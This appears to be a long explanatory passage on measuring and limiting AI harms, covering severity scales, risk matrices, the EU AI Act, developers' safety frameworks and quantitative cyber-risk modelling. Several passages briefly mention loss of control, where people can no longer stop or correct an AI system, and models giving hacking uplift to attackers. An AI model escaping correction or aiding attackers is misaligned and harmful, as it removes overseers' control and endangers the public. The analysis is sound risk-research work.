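It is easy to count the people affected by a privacy harm but hard to judge how badly they were harmed. A leak of a million email addresses affects far more people than a leak of a hundred patients' HIV status, but most people would rather have their email address leaked. An auditor checking for discrimination can measure a gap in selection rates without learning how much a rejection harmed anyone. Damage to institutions is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe how an election would have gone without the AI-generated propaganda.

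The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer three criteria for harms like these. Scale is how grave the harm is for those affected, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is the extent to which they cannot be restored to a position at least as good as before.

| Invented example | Scale | Scope | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals patients' HIV status | High | 100 people | High, since nobody can make others forget it |
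| A shop's assistant leaks email addresses | Low | 1 million people | Moderate, since people can change their address |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants | Depends on their other prospects | 500 people | Low at first, high once someone else has the job |

The criteria suggest things to test, though they do not rank the three examples. An employer could require that its staff find and reverse 95% of wrongful rejections within a week, before anyone else gets the job. It could then plant some wrongful rejections and time the response.

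### What a single rating leaves out

A hazard can have several outcomes, and a severity rating may describe the worst credible outcome or the average one. Suppose that one in fifty of the serious harms from the hospital's medication lists is a death. If the lists cause one serious harm a year, the hospital should expect one death every fifty years. Analysts who rate the severity as "death" and the likelihood as "once a year" would overstate the risk of death by a factor of fifty.

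To avoid this, the FAA (2023), in its order on safety risk management, tells analysts to rate the severity of each effect separately and to estimate the likelihood of an effect at that level of severity. It also lets them ignore effects with a probability below 10⁻¹¹, which sets a numerical threshold for "credible". Without such a threshold, two analysts can disagree about the worst credible case just because one of them imagines more extreme outcomes.

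A severity rating may also measure either the harm to each person or the total harm. On the military scale, a billing system that overcharges a million customers by $10 each causes a "catastrophic" loss, because the total is $10 million, while one that costs a family their $300,000 home causes a "marginal" loss. A rating based on the loss per person would rank the lost home as more severe.

Severity also depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI experts, one participant gave the example of a formula that estimates kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. Compared with an accurate blood test, the formula leads to more deaths. But some of those patients might not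 get the blood test, because their insurance doesn't cover it. The expert asked whether to rate the absolute harm or the difference from such an alternative. The survey's severity scale does not specify which.

### When a few accidents dominate the average

Even a ratio scale can give a misleading average if the harms vary enormously. Suppose that of 1,000 accidents, 990 cost $1,000 each, nine cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million. The average is about $102,000, and the worst accident accounts for 98% of the total. A team that studied 100 of these accidents at random would have a 90% chance of missing the worst one. It would then typically estimate an average of about $1,900, more than fifty times too low.

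Some losses roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is:

> P(loss > *x*) = (*x*₀ ÷ *x*)^α

Here *x*₀ is the smallest loss, and a lower α means that extreme losses are more common. When α is above 1, the worst fraction *q* of accidents causes a share *q*^(1 − 1/α) of total losses. The worst 1% of accidents cause 10% of losses at an α of 2, and 66% at an α of 1.1. When α is 1 or below, the formula gives no finite average loss, and the recorded average tends to keep growing as more accidents happen.

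Real losses have an upper limit, and engineers can sometimes set it. If an AI agent pays from an account that never holds more than $10,000 and has no credit, no single payment can lose more than that. A tester can check this cap directly, instead of estimating a loss distribution before there is any accident data.

### What 272 experts rated

Society-wide harms have few records to average, so researchers ask experts. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

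The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, but only those they considered themselves qualified to judge. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" (1) to "catastrophic" (5). A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion or global democratic collapse. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would carry on as before, and again on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average ratings:

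| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

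Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, five stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

The average level has the same flaw as the averages for the two purchasing systems. False information has an average level only 1% lower than dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is 40% lower, so the chance of catastrophe is the more useful column. Neither column measures severity alone. The lowest level includes no harm at all, so an expert who thinks a harm is unlikely will give it a low rating however bad it would be.

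The levels also equate different kinds of harm inconsistently. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, which is roughly $1 million per casualty. The top of level 4 is a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death, while level 5 starts at $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. In pilot tests, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This change left a loss of $50 billion without a level.

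The word "catastrophic" may also suggest a single disaster, but not every expert rated it that way. One expert argued that AI-assisted scams were already "well above the catastrophic $20B level". The published scale has no $20 billion level, so the expert had probably spread $100 billion evenly over five years. On that reading, losses from ordinary fraud can add up to a catastrophic total.

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including loss of privacy, discrimination and damage to democracy, but has no column for psychological harm. This may help explain why overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts named their top three concerns.

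Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. The ratings are reasonable evidence of what worries these experts, but poor evidence that the chance of a catastrophe from, say, power centralization is 18% rather than 5%.

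### How large, how often and how well known

Fairness research has the opposite problem, with plenty of data but little agreement on what counts as harm. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, examined 21 metrics for judging hiring tools. They found that 20 measure how large an unfairness is, but not how likely it is to occur. The other measures how well a program can guess a sensitive attribute, such as an applicant's gender, from the other data. Of 28 sets of published results, 21 included no estimate of variability.

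An average gap doesn't show how often the gap is large. Suppose a hiring tool's selection rate for one group averages 85% of its rate for another, and a ratio below 80% counts as discrimination. If the ratio is normally distributed across hiring rounds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 16% of rounds fall below the limit. With a standard deviation of 10 points, 31% do.

Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in which a language model called GritLM ranked equally qualified applicants whose names suggested different races and genders. They compared the rates at which Black and white men ranked among the top 50 candidates for each job. The lower rate averaged 76% of the higher one (95% confidence interval 75.9% to 76.8%). Under the 80% rule, a convention from US employment practice, 55% of the rankings were discriminatory. With a limit of 66.6%, which they based on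 statistical significance, only 21% of the same rankings were discriminatory.

Both figures should be compared with chance, which Wilson and colleagues do not do. A lottery that picked 50 people from two equally large groups would break the 80% rule in up to 48% of draws, and the ratio would fall below 66.6% in up to 12%. The stricter definition of discrimination therefore separates the model from a lottery more clearly, although it makes the problem look rarer. The ratio also does not show which group did worse, so the 55% can include rankings that favoured Black men.

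Risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risk, adds a rating for the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate. Knowledge is strong if people understand the phenomenon well, have plenty of reliable data, make reasonable assumptions and broadly agree, and weak if at least one of these conditions clearly fails. Wilson and colleagues rate their own knowledge as weak despite the narrow confidence interval, partly because no human recruiter reviewed the rankings. By the same criteria, the knowledge behind the Delphi ratings is weak, since the experts had few precedents for many of the risks and disagreed most about the extremes.

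The paper proposes putting severity, variability and strength of knowledge on a one-page report card, but nobody has tested whether it helps. The overall verdict can be wrong, as in the paper's own example, where the card lists moderate harm and weak knowledge but gives a verdict of "very high risk". The criteria in the appendix use exactly that combination as an example of moderate risk. The higher verdict would make sense only if the assessors were judging the worst rankings instead of the average.

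### Whether harms should share a scale

Some people object to putting deaths, lost privacy and damaged elections on one scale at all. A common scale implies that enough small harms add up to a large one, so that some number of $10 overcharges is as bad as a death. Someone who thinks no number of overcharges could justify a death will reject any exchange rate, however good the data behind it and however carefully a committee chose it.

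Saeri and colleagues admit that they cannot say how many deaths equal systematic voter suppression, but they used one scale so they could compare 24 risks without leaving out whole kinds of harm. Organisations must sometimes make such comparisons. A hospital that spends its last £100,000 on data security instead of another pharmacist has made one, even if it never wrote it down. But a common scale is a poor basis for a safety requirement, because a team could offset extra deaths with fewer privacy breaches. Setting a separate limit for each serious kind of harm is better, with different kinds compared only when choosing among systems that meet every limit.

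That choice rarely needs an exact exchange rate. Suppose one version of the hospital's model causes two serious injuries and 100 privacy breaches a year, and another causes three injuries and ten breaches. The hospital only has to decide whether one more injury is worse than 90 more breaches. If its patients and staff agree that one injury is worse than even 900 breaches, they can choose the first version without agreeing on the exact rate.

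## Combining severity and likelihood into a decision

After the hospital chooses between two versions of its model, it still needs a rule for deciding whether the chosen version is safe enough to use. Engineers and regulators have several such rules, and a hazard can pass one and fail another.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. About ten times a year, the agent pays an invoice twice, which costs $1,000 each time. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a fraudster tricks the agent into sending $100 million. Both hazards have an expected loss of $10,000 a year.

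### Two hazards under four rules

A risk matrix is a table with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. The analyst picks a category for each and reads off a rating. This is the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, with the numerical ranges that its appendix offers as an example:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
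| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 10⁻⁶) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Double payments are frequent but negligible, so they rate "medium". The fraud is remote but catastrophic, so it rates "serious".

Under an expected-loss rule, the two hazards tie. The company would pay up to $10,000 a year to get rid of either.

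An exceedance limit caps the probability of losing more than a stated amount. Suppose the company accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of losing more than $1 million. The fraud is ten times too likely to meet this limit. Double payments meet it because it would take more than 1,000 of them in a year to lose that much, but this result assumes no single fault can duplicate hundreds of payments at once.

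A prohibition ignores likelihood altogether. The company could ban any agent that is able to send away $100 million, however unlikely that is.

Now suppose better fraud checks cut the chance of the fraud to 1 in 2 million a year.

| Rule | Double payments | Fraud at 1 in 10,000 | Fraud at 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | Medium | Serious | Medium |
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50 |
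| Exceedance limit | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Prohibition | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

The matrix now gives both hazards the same rating, although double payments cost 200 times as much on average.

Expected loss works well for losses that the company can absorb and that happen often enough to average out. Over ten years, double payments will cost close to $100,000. The fraud will probably cost nothing, but it might bankrupt the company, and a good average wouldn't help then. An exceedance limit addresses this problem but doesn't distinguish a loss of $2 million from one of $2 billion, so a careful company would set limits at several amounts. Prohibition makes sense when nobody can estimate the likelihood, or when no benefit could justify the harm. It is also easy to test, since an auditor only has to check whether the agent can reach that much money. However, it prevents the company from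 using the agent for its largest bills.

### Why matrices produce ties and reversals

The bands in a matrix can be very wide. A catastrophic hazard with a probability of 9 in 10,000 is 450 times as likely as one with a probability of 2 in a million, but both are "remote" and both rate "serious". *Quantitative vs. Qualitative ESOH Risk Assessments* (Smith, 2012), a conference talk on the standard, puts two worked examples in this band, with probabilities of about 1 in 9,000 and about 1 in 770,000.

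Ratings can also put hazards in the wrong order. A "serious" hazard with a 2 in a million chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $20, while a "medium" hazard with a 9 in 10,000 chance of losing $9 million has an expected loss of $8,100, about 400 times as much.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique, shows that both faults are general. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the geometry on a graph with severity on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. All hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher severity needs a lower probability to give the same product. The cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so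 they can't follow the curve. The curve cuts through cells instead, and hazards on both sides of it get the same rating.

Cox's minimum requirement for a matrix is that every hazard in a red (worst) cell should have a higher expected loss than every hazard in a green (best) cell. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge. The equal-risk curve through the middle of a shared edge would slope downwards, so part of the green cell would lie above the curve and part of the red cell would lie below it.

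Two more conditions seem just as modest. A small increase in probability and severity should not move a hazard straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour, at least in the red and green cells. For a three-colour 3×3 or 4×4 matrix, only one colouring meets all these conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right corner is red (one cell in the 3×3 matrix, four in the 4×4), and everything else is yellow. Few designers seem to have used it. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum-industry magazine, reports that most of the papers examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

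The military matrix meets Cox's minimum condition for financial losses. With the ranges in the appendix, every "high" hazard has an expected loss of at least $10,000, and every "low" hazard has an expected loss of less than $1,000. But "medium" includes catastrophic hazards with any probability above zero, however small, because a hazard that could kill someone can't be rated lower unless it is eliminated. This preference for severity over expected loss is deliberate and reasonable, but it means that the ratings don't rank hazards by expected loss.

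Matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual situation. Suppose a matrix has two bands on each side, split at 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1, and the probability and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales rates "low", and the product of the two is 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 rates "medium", but its product is only 0.065. Every "medium" hazard in this example has a smaller product than every "low" one. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless" because ranking the hazards at random would be more accurate.

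Two organisations can also give the same hazard opposite likelihood ratings. Hobbs and Li list the military probability levels beside NASA's, which divide the range from 0 to 100% into five equal bands. An event with a 15% chance is "not likely", the lowest level, on NASA's scale but "frequent", the highest, in the military appendix.

### When a matrix is good enough

Defenders of risk matrices usually say they are for setting priorities when the numbers are poor. Smith reports that the Pentagon decided against making numerical probabilities mandatory after a study it had sponsored warned that they could lead to wrong conclusions and a false sense of certainty. Smith recommends verbal ratings for simple or urgent programmes, for less severe hazards and where failure data are scarce. These ratings are quick, cheap and easy for everyone involved to understand. Smith recommends numbers for severe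 hazards and for requirements that already contain a probability, such as a limit of one in a million on accidental detonation. The military standard generally gives representative data preference over verbal ratings where such data exist.

This is a fair reason to use a matrix when deciding which hazards to study first, but a poor one for relying on it to decide that a system is safe. An analyst who thinks a probability lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200 has to choose between "remote" and "occasional", and readers of the rating can't see the uncertainty. Writing down the range requires no more data and shows more of that uncertainty. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further, calling for fully quantitative assessment that expresses uncertainty with probability distributions.

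A matrix can also put nearly identical accident rates in different risk categories. In Smith's talk, a fleet of 20,000 armoured trucks had 21 fatal rollovers in just under five years. That is slightly more than 1 per 1,000 trucks, so by the appendix's numbers the hazard is "occasional" and its risk "high". Two fewer accidents would have made the hazard "remote" and its risk "serious", and a decision about the whole fleet should not depend on so small a difference.

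### What "risk" means in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't say how to combine them. The method matters because the Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, sets requirements for high-risk ones and leaves most others unregulated. Gasiola and colleagues argue that "probability", "severity" and "combination" are all open to interpretation, and that different readings put the same system in different risk classes.

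The word "probability" leaves open how to handle uncertainty, as well as which event to measure. A provider that sees no harm in 30 trials could report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this rewards providers for collecting little data. They unfairly attribute the zero to frequentist statistics, which also supplies the upper confidence bound. Using that bound would reverse the incentive, because after 30 trials without harm the provider would have to report about 10% and could lower that figure only by running more trials. A regulator more worried about needless red tape could use the lower bound. Gasiola and colleagues don't choose between the bounds, but recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations.

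Severity is harder because the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Courts sometimes put a price on such harm. An EU court, for example, ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But freedom of expression and the rule of law have no accepted price, and the Commission said it could not express the Act's effects on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how far they interfere with a right, and inferring the order from court rulings and legislation. Such a ranking would help sort systems into classes but, like severity categories, would not be enough to calculate an expected loss.

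The paper discusses four readings of "combination". The company's two hazards can stand in for harms that the Act covers, with each hazard belonging to a separate system.

| Reading | Invented cut-off | Double payments | Fraud at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | Over $5,000 a year | High-risk | High-risk |
| Severity first | Examine only harms over $1 million | Not examined | Examined |
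| Probability first | Examine only harms expected at least once a year | Examined | Not examined |
| Balancing | Weigh risk against benefits, and the effect of regulation against its cost | Depends on the system's purpose | Depends on the system's purpose |

According to Gasiola and colleagues, the order in which a regulator considers severity and probability changes the outcome. In the table, this happens because nobody looks again at the systems excluded by the first cut-off. A regulator with the resources to apply both cut-offs to every system would get the same list in either order.

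They conclude that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. It generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, regardless of how often this would cause harm. That fits badly with expected risk, which counts a severe harm as minimal if it is rare enough. The balancing appears in the exceptions. For example, employers may use AI to infer their workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons.

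Parts of the Act fit the severity-first reading less well. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to, so likelihood is part of the ban. Gasiola and colleagues treat likelihood as a second step, after severity. Providers of systems on the Act's high-risk list can also avoid that classification if they judge that their system poses no significant risk. The severity-first reading is plausible, but it is a scholarly interpretation. Until the Commission or a court settles the method, providers can defend one that suits them better.

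### How much risk is tolerable, and who decides

Each of these rules needs a limit, and how people set it can matter more than the rule. The hospital expected one serious harm a year from its AI-drafted medication lists, compared with three when doctors wrote them by hand. The system fails the hospital's fixed limit of 0.2 a year, but it would easily pass if the limit were the doctors' rate.

British safety law instead requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a second check would cost the hospital £40,000 a year and reduce serious harms from 1 to 0.2 a year, or £50,000 for each harm prevented. If the hospital values preventing one at £200,000, it has to buy the check, even though the system already does better than doctors. If the check cost £8 million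 a year, or £10 million per harm prevented, the hospital could probably refuse it.

MIL-STD-882E has a similar rule. Programmes should eliminate a hazard if possible, and otherwise reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". The standard also ranks safeguards from most to least effective: designing the hazard out, design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. For the payment agent, an account that never holds more than $10,000 would be near the top, and a memo telling staff to watch for fraud would be at the bottom. For catastrophic or critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone, as the hospital does when its only safeguard is a person who checks the lists.

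All three standards have weaknesses. A fixed limit is easy to enforce but does not account for the alternative. A hospital that rejects the AI because it harms one patient a year goes back to doctors who harmed three. Comparison with people does not account for scale. If a medical chatbot makes half as many mistakes per consultation as doctors, and its mistakes are equally serious, it still causes five times as much harm when it gives ten times as many consultations. ALARP depends on how much an organisation thinks preventing a harm is worth, and the organisation paying for the safeguard has a reason to set that value low. A sensible compromise is to set a fixed limit and apply ALARP below it. The hospital might refuse any system that harms more patients than its doctors did, then keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far too much for the harm it would prevent.

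The person who sets the limit should not be the only one who benefits from a generous limit. Under the military standard, an official with the right authority must accept each risk before anyone is exposed to it. For "serious" and "high" risks, a representative of the users must also agree. During tests, that representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people exposed. By contrast, the commander of Arnold Engineering Development Complex approves "high" risks without consulting anyone outside the centre, informs two higher safety offices within five working days, and has the risks reviewed every year. This rule does not cover the standard's "serious" risks, because the centre calls them "medium".

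The hospital's patients have no such representative unless the hospital appoints one. They bear the harm, while the hospital saves the staff time.

### When the result is undecided

The hospital's risk estimate is uncertain. Suppose the hospital adds safeguards and estimates the residual risk at 0.15 serious harms a year, under its limit of 0.2. If the estimate's bounds are 0.05 and 0.6, the limit lies between them, so the result is undecided, as it would be under the menu app's decision rule.

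When the result is undecided, the hospital can test more, add another safeguard or use the system less. If it used the model for only a quarter of its patients, and they were typical of the rest, the upper bound would fall to 0.15 and the system would meet the limit.

Waiting can also harm patients. If doctors cause three serious harms a year, even the upper bound of 0.6 would be a large improvement, and another year of testing could leave more patients injured than using the system would. The hospital might reasonably go ahead for that reason. It should then record that it accepted an undecided result because it expected waiting to do more harm, not that the system met the limit.

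AI developers have made some decisions this way. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability for which its rules require stronger safeguards. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, so treating the August result as a pass would have been a mistake.

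### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The term "Critical" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of the documents in which AI developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of the commitments are voluntary. The frameworks generally use "if-then" rules, which require the developer to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability.

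A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, for instance, if it can use the right tools to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A separate judgement covers how many people will try to misuse the model and how much damage they would do. Using such a threshold resembles the severity-first approach, since the ability to cause severe harm triggers the safeguards before anyone has estimated how likely the harm is.

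*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. No company scored above 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part closest to combining severity and likelihood.

None of the twelve frameworks states how much risk the company will accept as a product of severity and probability. Two come close by quantifying severity. xAI's framework sets its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would tolerate, so outsiders cannot check whether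 a model is within the limit. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score, but Stelling and colleagues found no apparent link between the score and any scenario of how harm would happen.

The thresholds are mostly vague. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift", meaning help that makes an attacker noticeably more capable, without defining how much help is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is one of the few with a number. It is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No framework sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

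Developers can also change their thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August 2025, left them out. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. Each developer could make that argument about the others, so all of them could end up with weak safeguards without anyone having decided that the total risk was acceptable.

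The scores call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged the companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. They work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Some of the frameworks are also out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they scored. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August.

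OpenAI has also published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could in principle pose a catastrophic risk under only one of them. Under California's law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. That gives companies a reason to make few or vague commitments, which are hard to break.

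OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which then decides. Almost none of the twelve companies commit to asking outsiders how much risk to accept, although most of the casualties would be outsiders.

A developer could turn its definition of severe harm into an exceedance limit by adding a probability, for example at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its models contribute to more than 100 deaths. It would then need evidence about the likelihood of attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

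## Estimating risk where likelihood cannot be tested directly

Developers cannot sample next year's cyberattacks the way the hospital can sample its medication lists. The number of attacks depends on how many people try, their success depends on the victims' defences, and the damage depends on what the attackers reach. For loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, there are no past catastrophes to count. Developers can test what a model can do, but capability is only one input to the risk. A mediocre hacking model that saves thousands of fraudsters an hour a day may add much more risk than a brilliant one that no criminal can get hold of.

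Where likelihood cannot be tested directly, a numerical risk estimate has to combine tests with records and judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step method for doing this. It comes from SaferAI, the group that scored developers' safety frameworks.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The analysts start by choosing scenarios, each with its own attacker, target and method. In cybersecurity these combine in 560 ways, so they keep the combinations that are realistic, mostly have a track record, and leave room for AI to make a difference. For example, they exclude amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence contractor.

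Next, they split each scenario into four factors:

> expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per successful attack

This is the usual risk equation with exposures divided into attackers and attempts, because AI may both draw in new criminals and let existing ones work faster. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the team also splits the probability of success by step. For cyberattacks, it takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. Each step's probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the previous step.

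The third step is to estimate a baseline, the damage expected if attackers had no useful AI. In an invented ransomware scenario, 200 gangs might each attack ten firms a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $400,000 of damage per success, for a total of $40 million a year. The 5% might come from multiplying the probabilities of success at four stages of an attack, such as 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%.

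Analysts take the baseline from incident reports, case studies and other records, and a specialist then checks it. Murray and colleagues tested such checks by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who disputed all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

The fourth step is to pick an indicator of what an AI model can do. The team uses benchmarks because they are cheap and work for any model. Uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it, are closer to the real risk, but they cost more and their results go out of date when the next model is released.

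Most of the result depends on the fifth step, in which experts link the benchmark to the factors. They imagine a series of AI models, each able to solve one benchmark task and all the easier ones, and estimate every factor for each model. For example, they estimate how often a gang with a given model would get through the second step of its attack. For each estimate, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The group discusses the answers, and then everyone estimates again. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert supplies 400 numbers over the two rounds.

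Finally, a computer combines the estimates by simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Multiplying the best guesses would be simpler but usually wrong, because experts tend to report the most likely value, and that is below the average when the range is lopsided. For quantities such as damage, the team uses a distribution with this average:

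> average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the damage per attack is most likely $200,000 but could be anything from $100,000 to $1.5 million, the average is $400,000, twice the best guess.

Suppose AI then increases the number of gangs in the ransomware scenario by 25%, attempts per gang by 20%, the success rate by 20% and damage per success by 10%. Together, these modest increases nearly double the expected damage, to $79 million a year.

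An analyst can also work backwards from a tolerable level of risk to a testable requirement. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an increase of $10 million a year in this scenario, about a quarter of the $39 million that unrestricted AI would add. If the increase is roughly proportional to the share of gangs that get useful help from the model, safeguards have to block about three in four of the gangs that would otherwise get it. Testers can attack the safeguards to check this, but only testers as skilled and persistent as the gangs could give a conclusive answer.

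The simulation cannot show whether a developer meets an exceedance limit, because the spread of its results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average annual damage and not how much damage varies from year to year. A result of "90% confident that expected damage is below $100 million" is compatible with a small chance of $10 billion in damage next year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk when rare, enormous losses dominate the average, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

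### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

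They compared the no-AI baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best model available in October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and 12.5% of BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. The other was a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the rest, the team prompted Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different imaginary experts, and had one human specialist check for implausible values.

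With the AI of October 2025, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for amateur email fraud. The hypothetical model raised the damage further. A factor that drove the increase in one scenario could be irrelevant in another, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. There was also no clear sign that it would let ransomware gangs move from small firms to large ones, and the signs for infrastructure were mixed.

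In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall was an artefact, because the language model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the ransomware example, if the model raised the most likely damage from $200,000 to $250,000 but gave a range of only $200,000 to $300,000, the average would drop from $400,000 to $250,000 even though the best guess had gone up.

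The human experts and the language model had only one scenario in common, and their results for it show how much the answer depends on the estimator. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 11 times smaller, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk did differ by more than a factor of ten in places.

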